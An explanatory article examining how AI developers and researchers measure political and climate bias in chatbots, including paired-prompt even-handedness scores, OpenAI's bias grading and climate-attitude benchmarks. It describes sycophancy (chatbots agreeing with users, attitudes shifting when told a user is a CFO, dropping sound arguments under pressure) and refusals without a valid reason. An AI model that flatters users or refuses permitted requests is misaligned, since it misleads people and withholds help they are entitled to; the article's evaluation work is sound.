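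A company that uses its own model to grade its own models invites suspicion, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because two graders that each pass 90 per cent of pairs and pick their failures at random will agree 82 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

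OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. It describes about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with slants that range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
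- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing without a valid reason.

Among older models, o3 had a worst-case score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had one of 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Models strayed further from objectivity on charged liberal prompts than on charged conservative ones. These numbers are hard to interpret alone, because even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. The score of those examples would be a more useful comparison than zero.

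OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 per cent of US conversations on its consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, up to about 0.17 per cent of its political responses would show signs of bias, which is still low.

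#### Newer results

Anthropic has kept using the same 1,350 pairs. In September 2026 it reported an even-handedness score of 98.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The newer model was fairer when users asked for funny stories with a political point or asked it to persuade them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

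By October all three Claude 5.5 models scored 99 per cent on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site. The site did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result on the Anthropic pages it checked. In its own test of two of the models, AI judges from other developers passed 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the true pass rate could be as low as 82 per cent. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer version of its evaluation.

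A chatbot can score 99 per cent and still be seriously biased on one subject. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, an average of nine pairs per topic. A chatbot could fail all nine pairs on carbon taxes, pass everything else and score 99.3 per cent. Judging whether chatbots are fair about climate policy requires separate results for those topics.

#### What paired prompts miss

A chatbot that told every user they were right about the carbon tax could score well on even-handedness, because it would treat both sides alike, and still be sycophantic. OpenAI's list of faults is better suited to catching this, since it penalises a model for amplifying the user's view or offering political opinions of its own. Counting counter-arguments also helps, but more isn't always better, since someone who asks for a debate speech for one side may not want counter-arguments in it.

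Equal treatment can also conflict with the facts. If a user asks for an essay against a carbon tax on the grounds that carbon dioxide doesn't warm the planet, making it as well supported as an essay for the tax would require evidence that doesn't exist. Anthropic asks Claude to stay accurate on every topic, but a grader who looks for evidence of similar strength could mark an honest model down. Prompt pairs would be better if both sides accepted the settled findings and disagreed only about the tax.

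Anthropic's evaluation covers only one prompt and one answer at a time, so it can't show whether a chatbot changes its treatment of a policy under pressure, which was the subject of Breitbart's story. A longer version could have the chatbot explain the arguments for and against a carbon tax, then have one user object that the explanation is too favourable to the tax and another that it is too hostile. The chatbot might reasonably add a point that either user raised, but it would lose marks for dropping a sound argument because one of them disliked it.

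### What climate benchmarks count as balanced

Two benchmarks score the content of chatbots' climate attitudes, which means that somebody has to decide what balance looks like.

*EcoEval* assesses whether each of a model's policy choices would raise or lower emissions compared with the status quo. Lechtenbörger and colleagues asked models to draw up a climate policy by choosing values for 16 settings from En-ROADS, without specifying what the policy should achieve. For bioenergy, for example, a model could choose anything from a $25 subsidy to a $25 tax per barrel of oil equivalent. The models mostly chose values that would lower emissions, with some exceptions on bioenergy, nuclear power and population growth.

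The stated aim is to measure "balanced climate policy sentiment", but this method measures only the direction of emissions. It ignores costs, so the highest available carbon tax would score at least as well as a moderate one. Asking for a "climate policy" also suggests that the user wants lower emissions, and asking for an energy policy might have produced different choices. Lechtenbörger and colleagues interpret the exceptions as signs of an inconsistent understanding of trade-offs. That may be right, but a model's choice to tax nuclear power could also reflect the problem of radioactive waste, and the chosen value doesn't show which explanation is correct.

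In *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues instead used public opinion as the reference point. They gave 31 models 17 statements from a German survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had answered in 2024. Germany's environment ministry and environment agency sponsor the survey, and two of the five authors work at the agency. Seven statements are about feelings and ten are about how people think about the environment. Each set produces a score from 0 to 10.

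Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. However, 22 were within one standard deviation of the average, a range that covers about 68 per cent of Germans. Most of the models' scores would therefore be unremarkable for an individual German, though as a group the models are greener than the public.

Whether that is a bias depends on the statement. The statement that climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany is largely a claim about evidence, and a model could differ from the public on it because its answer better reflects that evidence. The statement that everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment can't be proved by evidence, so a model that agrees has taken a political position. Kunkel and colleagues write that the models' attitudes "seem to largely represent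 the scientific consensus on sustainability", which is a reasonable defence for the first statement but not for the second. An average over all the statements mixes the two kinds. Scoring factual statements and value statements separately would show how much of the difference is political.

The reference point also affects how green the models look. When asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most gave figures between €50 and €200. The German Environment Agency puts the climate damage at €300 a tonne, so by that standard those models are not green enough. But the agency's figure assumes that people discount the future by 1 per cent a year simply because it is later, which is an ethical choice. Many of the same models look rather ambitious compared with the average price of an EU emissions permit in 2025, which was about €73.

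Kunkel and colleagues also told three models about the user's job or beliefs, for instance that the user was a chief financial officer, and measured how far the models' attitudes shifted on the two scales combined. The average shift was 1.93 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5.2. The first two shifts are large, given that the 31 models' usual scores all lie between about 6 and 10.

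The UNESCO-UCL report treats these shifts as sycophancy, but a model that has just read "I am a CFO" may instead be predicting the CFO's answer. Many of the survey statements are in the first person, including one about the environment future generations will inherit that begins "It worries me". GPT-5.2 also responded in almost the same way whether the role belonged to the user or to the model itself, which fits this explanation. The models had to answer in a fixed format without explanations, so their answers didn't show whose opinion they were giving. A clearer test would be to compare the advice they give a CFO on a carbon tax with the advice they give an environmental campaigner.
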